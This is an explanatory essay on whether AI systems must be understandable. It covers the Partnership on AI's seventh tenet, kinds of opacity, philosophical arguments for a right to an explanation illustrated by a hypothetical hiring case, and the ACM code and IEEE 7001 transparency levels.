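# Must AI systems be understandable? The Partnership on AI's commitment and the duty to explain

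## The Partnership on AI's 2016 commitment and the terms it uses

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities, charities and media organisations that recommends how to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Five large technology companies announced it in September 2016 and gave it eight principles, called tenets. In the seventh, members say they believe the workings of AI systems should be "understandable and interpretable by people, for purposes of explaining the technology".

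AI systems help decide who gets a loan or which patients a hospital treats as high-risk, but the people who build these systems often cannot trace how they reach a given result. If the seventh tenet expresses a duty, it should be possible to state who owes an explanation, to whom, and what it must contain, but the tenet's wording leaves these questions open.

### A coalition of organisations

The founders presented the Partnership on 28 September 2016 at an IBM office in New York. The joint press release, in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), lists Amazon, DeepMind/Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman (2016), writing for the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, said the aim was to create a forum for open discussion that would also formulate best practices on hard ethical issues. The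 Partnership's own accounts differ on who the founders were. The timeline in *Progress Through Partnership* lists five companies, while the archived *Frequently Asked Questions* adds Apple as a sixth. Apple joined the board in January 2017, which probably explains the difference.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit and non-profit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Its annual report for 2025 lists 53% of revenue as corporate and the other 47% as philanthropic.

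The Partnership on AI's membership has roughly tripled since its early years. In April 2018, its founding executive director told a committee of the US Congress that it had more than 50 member organisations (Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). The Partnership's *Our Partners* gave a figure of 142 in June 2026, and its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) gave more than 150, in over 20 countries, a month later. The partner list in the 2025 report includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals. The list does not include Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

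Organisations apply to join the Partnership, its board votes on them, and for-profit partners then make a yearly contribution. Partners attend meetings, help to write recommendations and try them out in their own work. Unlike a medical board or a bar association, the Partnership does not license individuals, so an engineer at Microsoft has no licence from it to lose. Any obligation the tenets create therefore falls on organisations and rests on their public agreement.

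### What the seventh tenet commits members to

According to the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" all eight, which is a promise to try. The seventh is among the weakest. Four tenets start with "We will", including the promise to educate and listen to the public, one starts with "We are committed to", and one with "We strive to". Only the fourth and the seventh start with "We believe". The seventh thus states an opinion about what is important and does not commit members to any act. A company could sincerely hold that opinion while selling systems that nobody can understand. It would have some trouble claiming that it had endeavoured to uphold the belief, but a critic would find little else in the text to use against it.

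The tenet does not define "people", which could mean the engineers who built a system, the doctor who consults it, a regulator, or the patient. These groups need very different explanations, so a diagram that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. The tenet also contains no standard of understanding, no test outsiders could use to check whether a system complies, and no penalty for a member whose systems fail.

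The last words, "for purposes of explaining the technology", allow two readings. On a narrow reading, "the technology" means AI in general, and the purpose is public education. A company could then satisfy the tenet by publishing good introductory articles on machine learning. This reading fits one of the Partnership's founding goals, to advance public understanding of AI. But it makes the seventh tenet nearly repeat the second, in which members already promise to educate the public. It also fits badly with the rest of the sentence, which is about the operation of AI systems, because people can be taught how such systems work without every system being interpretable.

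On a broad reading, the purpose includes explaining what a particular system did to someone with a stake in the result. The founders clearly had this in mind. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the Partnership's first two chairs, gave an example in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* in the week of the launch. A doctor using an AI assistant might ask why it rated one patient as more likely than others to return to hospital or catch an infection there. Horvitz said that the ability to explain such reasoning was "way behind" the ability of systems to do it. The archived version of the Partnership's *About Us*, under the heading of fair, transparent and accountable AI, also described the need for "systems that can explain the rationale for inferences", a phrase Lyons repeated to Congress.

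Some outsiders interpreted the tenet even more broadly. A notice from McGill University paraphrased it as "working on AI technologies that are understandable and interpretable by people", which presents a belief as a programme of work and omits the purpose clause.

It is hard to establish why the wording is so loose, but legal review may be part of the reason. Horvitz told Xconomy that while the companies exchanged drafts, "you had the sense that there was some legal review going on", though he did not think anyone felt the final text was a compromise. This is one participant's impression of all eight tenets, so it does not establish why the seventh is loosely worded. But a text that company lawyers have reviewed for its business implications is unlikely to contain an enforceable promise by accident.

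The broad reading better describes what the founders wanted, but the tenet's wording commits members to less. Anyone who thinks a company owes an explanation to a rejected loan applicant or a worried patient will need an argument that doesn't rest on the tenet.

### Whether the tenets still bind members

In 2018 Lyons attached the tenets in full to the testimony, under a line stating that members of the Partnership "share" them. The Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2021) still referred to them, describing a culture of diversity and belonging as "embedded in our tenets".

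The full text of the tenets survives on the Partnership's archived website, but the current *About Us* page has only a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion). The tenets are also absent from the Partnership's ten-year timeline. In the PDF of its 2025 annual report, the Partnership credits its community with helping it to "uphold the tenets that guide us", but doesn't print them. The matching sentence in the web version, *Annual Report 2025*, omits those words.

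The Partnership has not clearly dropped the tenets, but it no longer displays them prominently and has no visible way to enforce them. Its governance page covers applications, board votes and contributions, but not the tenets or any sanction for a partner that ignores them. It is unclear from these public rules whether a new partner must formally accept the tenets. In the best-known dispute over members' conduct, the digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 and wrote that it had not managed to change the attitude of member companies.

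The Partnership pursued the subject through research, including an interview study of how organisations use explanations and a long-running project on documenting AI systems. In a July 2026 press release, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the responsible AI field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof. The Partnership is building a public tracker, due to open in spring 2027, where organisations will record what they are doing, and it plans an independent annual assessment of the results. These may eventually supply some of the checking that the tenets never had, but organisations take part by invitation, and the announcement mentions no penalties.

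In practice, the seventh tenet is a public statement from 2016 that critics can quote back to the companies that made it, but no one enforces it as a rule.

### Why a trained system is hard to explain

Older software mostly follows rules that a person wrote. Suppose a bank's program refuses any loan applicant whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. An applicant at 45% is refused because of that rule, and anyone who can read the rule can check that the program applied it correctly. The person at the bank who chose the 40% limit can defend it or admit that it was a guess.

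A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, gets its behaviour in another way. It takes in a list of numbers, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight of its own (w₁, w₂ and so on), adds up the results along with one further number b, and puts the total through a fixed function f:

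output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, until a single unit at the end produces a score. Programmers write the procedure that sets the weights, but nobody chooses the weights themselves. In training, a computer runs the network on the records of past borrowers, compares each score with what the borrower did, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times.

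Even a small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units each and one final unit has 12,301 learned numbers (2,100 in the first layer, 10,100 in the second and 101 in the final unit). The bank can print them all, and a clerk could redo the arithmetic by hand and get the same score, but the clerk still wouldn't learn why the applicant failed. Each unit in the first layer combines the applicant's debts with the other 19 inputs, and the network uses the same weights for every applicant. No line in the calculation corresponds to "too much debt". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of learned numbers.

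Horvitz told Xconomy that systems can pick up hidden biases from their training data, and that often even the designers do not notice until someone points to a bad decision. A biased hand-written rule can also go unnoticed, but a critic who gets hold of it can find the line that causes the bias.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People call a system opaque for at least three reasons, which the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The simplest is secrecy. A lender may use a short points table that any applicant could follow but refuse to show it, perhaps to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming it. Disclosing the table would completely remove this kind of opacity.

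People may also lack the expertise to understand a system. If a bank published its program in full, most applicants would still be unable to read the code. They would need someone to translate it for them or an expert to examine it on their behalf.

Complexity makes some systems opaque even to experts. Several companies let anyone download the complete weights of their language models, but specialists who study those weights still cannot read off why a model gave a particular answer. Of the three kinds of opacity, only complexity is a scientific problem. Disclosure, teaching or expert help can overcome secrecy and lack of expertise, at least where the owner is willing or the law requires it.

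In practice the three occur together. An applicant refused by a lender's private neural network faces all of them, and removing one may leave the applicant no better off. Companies can also conveniently blame complexity when the real obstacle is their own secrecy, so it is worth asking which kind is present before accepting that a system "cannot be explained". Here, an *opaque model* is one that people cannot follow from input to output, either because of its size and form or because its owner keeps it secret. A *readable model*, like the points table, has a form simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly.

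### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can follow how a system produces its outputs. The points table is highly interpretable, while the network of 12,301 numbers is barely interpretable. *Explainability* is the ability to explain why a system produced a particular output, for instance why this applicant was turned down. *Transparency* means giving outsiders relevant information about a system, including its data, testing, purpose and limits.

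A system can be transparent without being interpretable, and the reverse is also possible. A lender might be quite transparent about its network, publishing the training data and error rates, even though nobody can follow how the network reaches a score. Another might keep an interpretable points table secret. A lender with an opaque network can also apply a separate method after training to produce an *after-the-fact explanation* of each refusal. Such an explanation may sound plausible but be wrong, a problem that hardly arises with the points table. A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what the model did.

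Explanations also differ in scope. Some cover one output and others the whole model, and having one kind does not provide the other. A model may refuse one applicant because of debt but rely heavily on postcode across thousands of others. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know about the postcodes. Conversely, knowing that income matters most on average does not help an applicant who was refused for another reason.

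A duty to explain also has to specify who gives the explanation and to whom. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system, which may not be the organisation that built it. For example, a bank may buy its model from a software firm. The *affected person* is someone about whom the system makes or informs a decision, here the applicant. The bank, which deals with the applicant, may know little about the model, and the software firm that does know the model may never hear of the applicant.

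Under these definitions, the seventh tenet treats interpretability as a means of explaining and includes no promise of transparency about data or testing. The founders may not have intended such fine distinctions, and other writers define the terms differently. Many researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. Others reserve "interpretable" for readable models and "explainable" for opaque models with explanations added afterward. Some guidance on AI ethics counts the explanation of a single outcome as a form of transparency. When a company advertises "transparent AI", a customer therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether it means that the company publishes test results or that it gives each refused applicant a reason.

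## The view that people are owed an explanation, and what would count as one

The seventh tenet creates no duty to explain, so the case for one rests on four main arguments: affected people need reasons so that they can contest decisions or adapt to them; people with power must justify how they use it; someone must be able to answer for what a system does; and builders must understand a system to find its faults. Writers on AI ethics often conflate these arguments, but they require different information to be given to different people.

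Suppose Ana applies to be a shift supervisor at a supermarket chain. The chain screens applicants with a neural network it bought from a software firm. The firm trained the network on the records of past employees to estimate the chance that a new one will stay at least a year, and the chain interviews only applicants who score at least 60%. Ana scores 41% and gets a short rejection email. Nobody at the chain or the firm knows that her score is based on a mistake. Ana left the end date of her current job blank because she still has it, and the firm's program treated the job as ending on the day it began, so it recorded her three years there as unemployment.

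### Contesting decisions and planning ahead

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) bases the duty to explain on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. This interest is weighty wherever people cannot avoid being subject to a hierarchy, which for Vredenburgh includes private institutions that hand out important goods. Opaque rules threaten the interest, whether a computer or a bureaucracy applies them. If explanations protect it better than the alternatives, without placing too great a burden on decision-makers, people have a right to them.

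Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing, without an explanation, does not protect most people well enough. A critic might point to Kyle Behm, who applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down by every employer. All the applications involved personality tests, and Behm, recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Although nobody had explained the refusals, his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint with the US agency for equal employment. Vredenburgh answers that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score cannot easily contest this unless she also knows that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it may not be.

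Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people the general rules in plain terms, the reasons for those rules, general facts about how to satisfy them, and free access to an expert who can help. She does not ask for a personal account of every decision, which would cost too much. An Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments shows how much people can do when they know the general rules. Its software assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, which is false for seasonal workers. Once public campaigns had made the method known, people could correct their debt notices without knowing how the software had handled their own files.

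General rules would not have been enough for Ana, because her error is in the data, whereas the Australian one was in the rule. If the chain told her that long gaps in employment count against applicants, she would have no reason to think this applied to her.

Vredenburgh also asks less of employers than of welfare offices. A single refusal by one employer usually matters less than the loss of a benefit, so it may be enough for employers to justify their methods when statistics suggest unfairness. Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right extends in the labour market. This leniency depends on other employers deciding differently. If every supermarket buys the same network, the blank date will count against Ana at all of them.

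### Justifying power

Another philosopher, Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to people like Ana. The argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations use computational systems to exercise power: they shape other people's prospects and choices, and those people cannot do the same in return.
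2. Unless something extremely valuable is at stake, such power is permissible only if its holders follow proper procedures and have the right to wield it. Good results are not enough.
3. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the holders meet these conditions.
4. Nobody can find this out about an opaque system unless the people who use it can explain it.

Lazar supports the claim about publicity by imagining a town that picks 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. A constable who orders someone to pick up a wrapper cannot show that they have the authority to do so, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any.

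Because the explanation is mainly for the community, organisations need not explain each decision when they make it. They must be able to explain the system when asked, and can sometimes explain it privately to the public's representatives. This partly answers the worry that applicants will game any rule they know about, since the chain could let an inspector examine its system without publishing it.

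The argument applies less strongly to a supermarket than to a government. Governments act in the community's name, and some companies act on its behalf, as when online platforms enforce copyright law. An ordinary company acts only with the community's permission. Lazar thinks such a company must still show that it is entitled to its power, but may not have to meet the full procedural standards. A state employment office that used Ana's network would therefore owe more than the supermarket chain does.

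The software firm may also owe more. Lazar points out that the maker of COMPAS, a commercial program that informs American bail decisions, could affect dozens of jurisdictions with one instruction to its engineers. By the same reasoning, a firm that screens applicants for hundreds of employers has a power over job seekers that no single recruiter had.

### Having someone who can answer for the system

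*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of AI principles, including the Partnership's tenets. Four principles from medical ethics covered most of their content: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The paper added a fifth, "explicability", which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

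They argue that the other four principles depend on this one. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They cannot sensibly let it make a choice without knowing how it would choose. And they need some idea of why a bad outcome occurred to hold the system's makers responsible for it.

Either half of explicability, intelligibility or accountability, can exist without the other. The chain's head of recruitment could accept full responsibility for Ana's refusal without knowing anything about blank dates. An engineer at the software firm could find the error but have no power to reopen her application. A company can therefore satisfy one half and claim to have satisfied both. Floridi and colleagues count the Partnership's phrase "understandable and interpretable" as an expression of explicability, but the seventh tenet covers only intelligibility.

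Lazar asks for an audit trail for accountability, recording who made which choices and on whose authority. This record explains what the people around the network did, and a company can keep one no matter how opaque the network is.

### Finding faults

The argument from fault-finding is the easiest to accept. People who build a system that can harm others have a duty to look for its faults. Tests reveal only the faults that the test data trigger, but understanding how the system reaches its results can reveal others. Builders therefore owe it to the people at risk to gain that understanding where they can.

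The software firm could have tested its network thoroughly and still missed Ana's problem. It would have tested it on the files of people the chain had already hired, in which staff had filled in every end date. An engineer who asked why applicants with current jobs were scoring so badly would probably have found the error quickly.

This duty requires the firm to understand its program, but not to tell anyone anything. The firm could correct the program, leave Ana's refusal in place and say nothing to her. She would need one of the other arguments to claim an explanation.

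### Four kinds of account

"Explain this decision" can be a request for at least four things.

| Kind of account | Question it answers | Answer in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does the system turn inputs into outputs? | The network passes 40 inputs through layers of weighted sums to produce a score |
| Cause | What brought this result about? | A blank date became a three-year gap, which pulled the score below 60% |
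| Justification | Why is this a good basis for a decision? | People with long gaps tend to leave sooner, and the chain may fairly prefer people who stay |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different? | With a gap of less than a year, Ana would have scored above 60% |

A person can have any of these without the others. The chain might truthfully say that it had stronger candidates with more experience, even if experience had no effect on Ana's score. Lazar calls this a "mere justification" and argues that it cannot make a use of power legitimate, because it leaves out how the decision was made. Conversely, Behm knew the likely cause of his refusals but had no explanation of why a personality test was a good basis for them.

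*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. One of its main findings is that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, which narrows what an explanation has to cover. If Ana asks why the chain refused her rather than inviting her, the answer is the supposed gap. If she asks why it refused her but invited a less experienced colleague who had just left the same shop, the answer is the blank date, because the colleague had an end date to enter.

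Such questions are often easier to answer than a demand for every cause. Miller and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI* (2017) that the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases. The software firm could therefore give Ana a useful answer without understanding everything its network does.

Miller also found that people expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, are not satisfied by statistics alone, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows. Ana does not need to hear about the other 39 inputs. But somebody has to choose which causes to mention, and the chain has an interest in choosing ones that do not embarrass it. Miller's findings mostly concern the explanations people give and accept, and people accept false ones. Lazar insists that a feeling of understanding is not enough, citing followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory,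 who no doubt feel that they understand American politics.

### Why knowing the rule does not justify it

The firm could correct the date error and replace its network with a readable model of five rules. One rule might deduct ten points from anyone who submitted the form between midnight and 5 a.m., because past applicants who did so left their jobs sooner. Ana would fully understand this rule, but neither she nor the recruiter could say whether it is a fair reason to refuse anyone.

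Selbst and Barocas (2018) name the two problems in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot make sense of its rules even when they can inspect them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can make sense of the rules, but the rules rest on statistical patterns that defy intuition. A clear description of the rules solves only inscrutability. People then tend to judge a rule by whether it seems reasonable. This works in obvious cases, such as accepting a rule that gives credit for relevant experience or rejecting one that deducts points for a foreign surname. Intuition fails when a pattern is merely strange, and Selbst and Barocas argue that machine learning is most valuable for finding such patterns.

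Most research on explainability aims to let people assess whether a decision is justified, as Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. If Selbst and Barocas are right, even a perfect description of a model will often not be enough for them to do that.

Selbst and Barocas propose looking at how people built the model, including which options they considered and rejected, and under what constraints. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, likewise separates the transparency of the process behind a system from the transparency of its outcomes, and requires both before a project counts as justifiable. In Ana's case, questions about the process would include why the firm chose to predict how long people stay rather than how well they work, who set the threshold at 60%, and whether anyone checked if the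 midnight rule penalises people who work evening shifts. No account of her individual score could answer these. A record of careful work gives critics something to examine when they can't judge a rule by intuition. It doesn't prove that the rule is fair, and Selbst and Barocas say only that it can sometimes justify one.

### What each person needs

To contest the refusal, Ana needs to know which factor mattered most and what data about her it was based on. A counterfactual would give her much of this information. For example, the chain could write that it would have invited her if her employment gap had been under a year, and she would know at once that something was wrong.

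Counterfactuals are less helpful for planning. The easiest way to raise her score might be to answer question 14 of a questionnaire differently, which would not make her a better supervisor. Vredenburgh thinks it is better to tell people what generally causes success, such as the experience that helps supervisors last in the job, partly because this encourages them to gain that experience rather than just imitate its signs.

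The recruiter has to decide whether to follow the score, and to answer Ana if she complains. That requires knowing the main factors, the reasons for using them and the system's known weaknesses, including whether a small change in the data would reverse the result. A list of weights would be useless to the recruiter. But the engineer needs to understand the mechanism, and has to trace the cause past the "gap" to the line of code that misread the date.

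A regulator checking for discrimination has to look beyond Ana's case. Vredenburgh cites an American rule of thumb under which a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's success rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. If the chain invites 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 70%, so the procedure is suspect. The regulator would then want the justification for the rules and the record of how the firm developed them.

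### The objection that people are opaque too

Before the chain bought its network, a recruiter might have glanced at Ana's CV, felt no enthusiasm and written that she was "not the right fit". In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics apply a double standard when they accept this from people but demand to see the inner workings of machines. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but object to the kind of explanation that many proposals call for.

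People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons do not reveal the mental process behind them, which people often do not know themselves. Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected both judges and jurors. They add that judges who have settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to support it, and that appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. Group decisions are not necessarily better, since people can be swayed by the mere form of a reason. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies".

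Society accepts explanations of people's behaviour that refer to what they believed and wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the "intentional stance". If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks for a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides, so machines should have to supply reasons at the same level. They think this is feasible. For example, an insurer could tell a driver which factors raised the price, or that fewer trips at night would have earned the cheapest rate.

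Asking for more could keep better systems out of use. Zerilli and colleagues criticise a House of Lords committee for opposing any system that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. An article in The Psychologist reports a research team's similar warning against holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards than "human counterparts that we delude ourselves to understand". As the article notes, much depends on whether the algorithms are in fact more accurate, and the chain would have to show that its network chooses better than its recruiters did.

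### Replies to the objection

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that ordinary reasons, which cite beliefs and aims, are sometimes useless. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this does not tell anyone what to repair. Similarly, the network did "believe" that Ana had been out of work for three years, but only the program's design shows why.

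Engineers can inspect and alter software far more easily than anyone can inspect or alter a brain, and they are responsible for what they design. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should by default ask more of machines than of humans, unless the burden is too great. This reply succeeds for engineers and accident investigators, but it does not show that passengers, or Ana, should receive the design.

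Their other argument is weaker. A network that recognises dogs in pictures might rely on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of one pixel. This quantity doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs, so nobody can state the network's reasons in ordinary terms, and a simplified version might not be faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that such networks need a design-level explanation and therefore a double standard. But a machine that cannot supply ordinary reasons already fails the standard that Zerilli and colleagues apply to people, so a single standard would be enough to rule out using it on Ana's application.

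Lazar avoids comparing brains with networks. An office staffed by people can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, who had authority to decide and whether it treated similar cases alike, without looking inside anyone's head, and an office that uses software can do the same. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, reaches a compatible conclusion, that public agencies should keep the existing human standard when they use AI, so that they remain fully responsible and people can question them in ordinary language.

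Holding people and machines to the same standard also doesn't settle how high that standard should be. If recruiters often invent their reasons, the chain may owe applicants better reasons from its recruiters too. Since Zerilli and colleagues accept that higher stakes call for more transparency, they have reason to expect more of it from a network that screens for hundreds of employers than from one recruiter. They even accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

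The objection defeats the claim that every affected person is entitled to see a model's inner workings, but none of the four arguments depends on that claim. The argument from fault-finding justifies asking more of machines than of people, because engineers can inspect and repair machines. The arguments from power and responsibility apply to organisations whether they make decisions by software or by committee.

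Self-advocacy is the most disputed ground for a right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right, even for a specific bureaucratic decision, and Vredenburgh, who defends a version of the self-advocacy argument, is cautious about applying it to hiring. The argument is strongest where a decision rests on false information, because Ana cannot correct a record she has never seen. The chain owes her at least the main reason for its refusal, the data behind it, and the name of someone who can put it right.

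## What professional codes and technical standards ask for

If the supermarket chain owes Ana a reason for its refusal, somebody has to find that reason, and an engineer at the software firm is best able to do so. The seventh tenet applies to organisations, so it puts no duty on this engineer. Professional codes apply to individuals and technical standards to products, so either might cover the engineer's work.

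### What makes an obligation professional

Medicine is the usual model of a profession. Doctors form a defined group, since nobody may practise without a licence. They have knowledge that patients lack and cannot easily check. Because patients have to trust them, doctors accept duties to patients and the public that take priority over an employer's instructions. A licensing board can punish a doctor who breaks these duties, in the worst case by ending their career.

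AI work fits this model poorly. The engineer has special knowledge, but nobody needs a licence to train a neural network, so no board can revoke one. Ana's network may also be the work of a statistician, a psychologist who wrote the questionnaire and a manager who chose what to predict, and these people have no common training or professional body. Their client is the supermarket chain, and nobody at the firm will ever meet Ana.

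The philosopher Paula Boddington examines what codes of ethics can do in AI in *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The University of Oxford's page on the authority of these codes, which refers readers to the book, traces that authority to professional sanctions or to outside pressure, such as from consumer groups. AI is so diverse that there may be no professional body to impose sanctions, which makes it harder to give codes authority than in medicine or engineering. Many people who work on AI belong to engineering bodies, but they can leave and keep working. General, aspirational codes may still provide a benchmark, though they may have little effect on anyone who chooses to ignore them.

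Boddington also hoped to encourage discussion of how professional codes can deal with the "black box" problem, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The problem is awkward for a code because professional responsibility normally assumes that professionals understand their own work. A structural engineer can show the calculations behind a beam, and another engineer can check them. The person who trained Ana's network can show the training procedure and the weights, but neither explains her score. According to an article in eolas Magazine, AI is also developing so fast that it is hard even to identify the unforeseen effects that might arise, and AI experts need people from outside the field to help detect them.

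### The computing profession's code and principles

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the Partnership on AI's partners, publishes the nearest thing to a general professional code for AI engineers. It adopted its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in 2018. Under the Code, computing professionals should disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". They should also evaluate systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning.

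This duty of transparency does not require the engineer to explain a particular output. An engineer who followed it would tell the supermarket chain that the firm had tested the network only on the complete files of past employees. That warning might have led someone to notice Ana's blank date. But the appropriate party here is most naturally the chain, as the customer, so the engineer could comply fully without Ana hearing anything.

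ACM wrote the Code for everyone who uses computing in a way that affects others, but it can discipline only its own members. The heaviest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled engineer would probably keep their job.

ACM's US policy council addressed explanation directly in a 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability. One of the statement's seven principles "encouraged" institutions that use algorithms to explain both the procedures the algorithms follow and the specific decisions they make. Another held institutions responsible for those decisions even when a detailed explanation is not feasible.

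Both ideas reappear in the nine principles that ACM published in October 2022. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) keeps the verb "encouraged" and applies it to managers, who "are encouraged to produce information" about procedures and decisions. The weak verb was deliberate, because elsewhere in the statement managers "should ensure" that their organisations record data, models and decisions for audit, and systems critical to life and well-being should have to pass independent checks.

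The 2022 principles also distinguish explanations from "after-the-fact rationalizations" that do not reflect the evidence or the process behind a decision. Telling Ana about other candidates' experience, which had no effect on her score, would be a rationalisation. A separate method might produce an account of the network's output long after training, and that account would still count as an explanation if it were faithful. Baeza-Yates and Matthews add that an incorrect explanation can be worse than none, for instance in medicine, where one symptom may point to many illnesses.

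Their principle of accountability is firmer. Public and private bodies should answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use, "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms produced them, and should answer for the whole system as they deploy it. The supermarket chain could not escape responsibility by blaming the software firm or the complexity of the network. A company might exploit this by accepting responsibility in general terms and treating explanations as optional. The principles partly guard against that by recommending higher requirements for transparency where a system has more impact, such as in hiring, and by stating that openness must come with a way for affected people to seek redress.

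ACM has no penalty for managers who ignore its principles. Baeza-Yates and Matthews describe the principles as "meant to be inspirational", and doubt that market forces will lead companies to protect people whose interests differ from the companies' own. They therefore want public policy to require, or at least encourage, explainability and audits.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

A technical standard expresses a value as properties that an assessor can look for, and a company that claims to meet the standard must show that its product has them. In December 2021 the IEEE, an engineering association that also publishes standards, approved IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard covers robots as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft in *IEEE P7001* and believed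 it was the first attempt at a standard on transparency.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the recipient finds meaningful. Explainability is the part of this that non-experts can use. Since different people need different information, the drafters set separate requirements for five groups:

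- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses.

For each group there is a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. Level 1 is something a well-designed system would already have or could easily add. Higher levels go beyond ordinary practice, and some depended on unfinished research when the drafters wrote them. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two scales, as they apply to robots:

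| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a written manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
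| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet the levels below, but a designer may meet the users' level for the simulation without providing the manual. Every level requires the specified property to be demonstrably present.

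Winfield and colleagues show how an assessment works with RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that has cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot for conversation. Assessors begin with the risks. A child might come to believe that the bear cares for them, hackers might get into it, and without a log nobody could investigate an accident. The example assumes that the makers respond to the last of these by adding a data logger. The assessors then look for evidence group by group:

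- *Users: levels 1 and 2.* Parents get a manual that covers the risks, and there is an interactive guide online.
- *General public: level 1.* The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up.
- *Safety certifiers: level 2.* The bear has a certificate under a European toy safety standard, and the makers can show certifiers how they validated it.
- *Accident investigators: level 2.* The data logger records what the bear sensed and did.
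- *Lawyers and expert witnesses: level 2.* The makers can hand over their ethical risk assessment.

RoboTED thus does fairly well without being able to explain why it did anything. For users, functions that answer "why" questions begin at level 3. In 2021 they were beyond the state of the art in robotics, but a toy connected to a current language model could easily produce a fluent answer. The definition's requirement of honesty is now harder to meet, since testing whether a robot has a "why" function does not establish that its answers are true.

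The same procedure can set requirements before anyone builds a product. In a second example, a company planning a hospital vacuum cleaner records that it will leave out some higher levels because the machine has only a few behaviours and does not learn. A designer who has to write this down at least considers what an explanation would be for. The software firm could not have given this reason for Ana's network, which learned everything it does.

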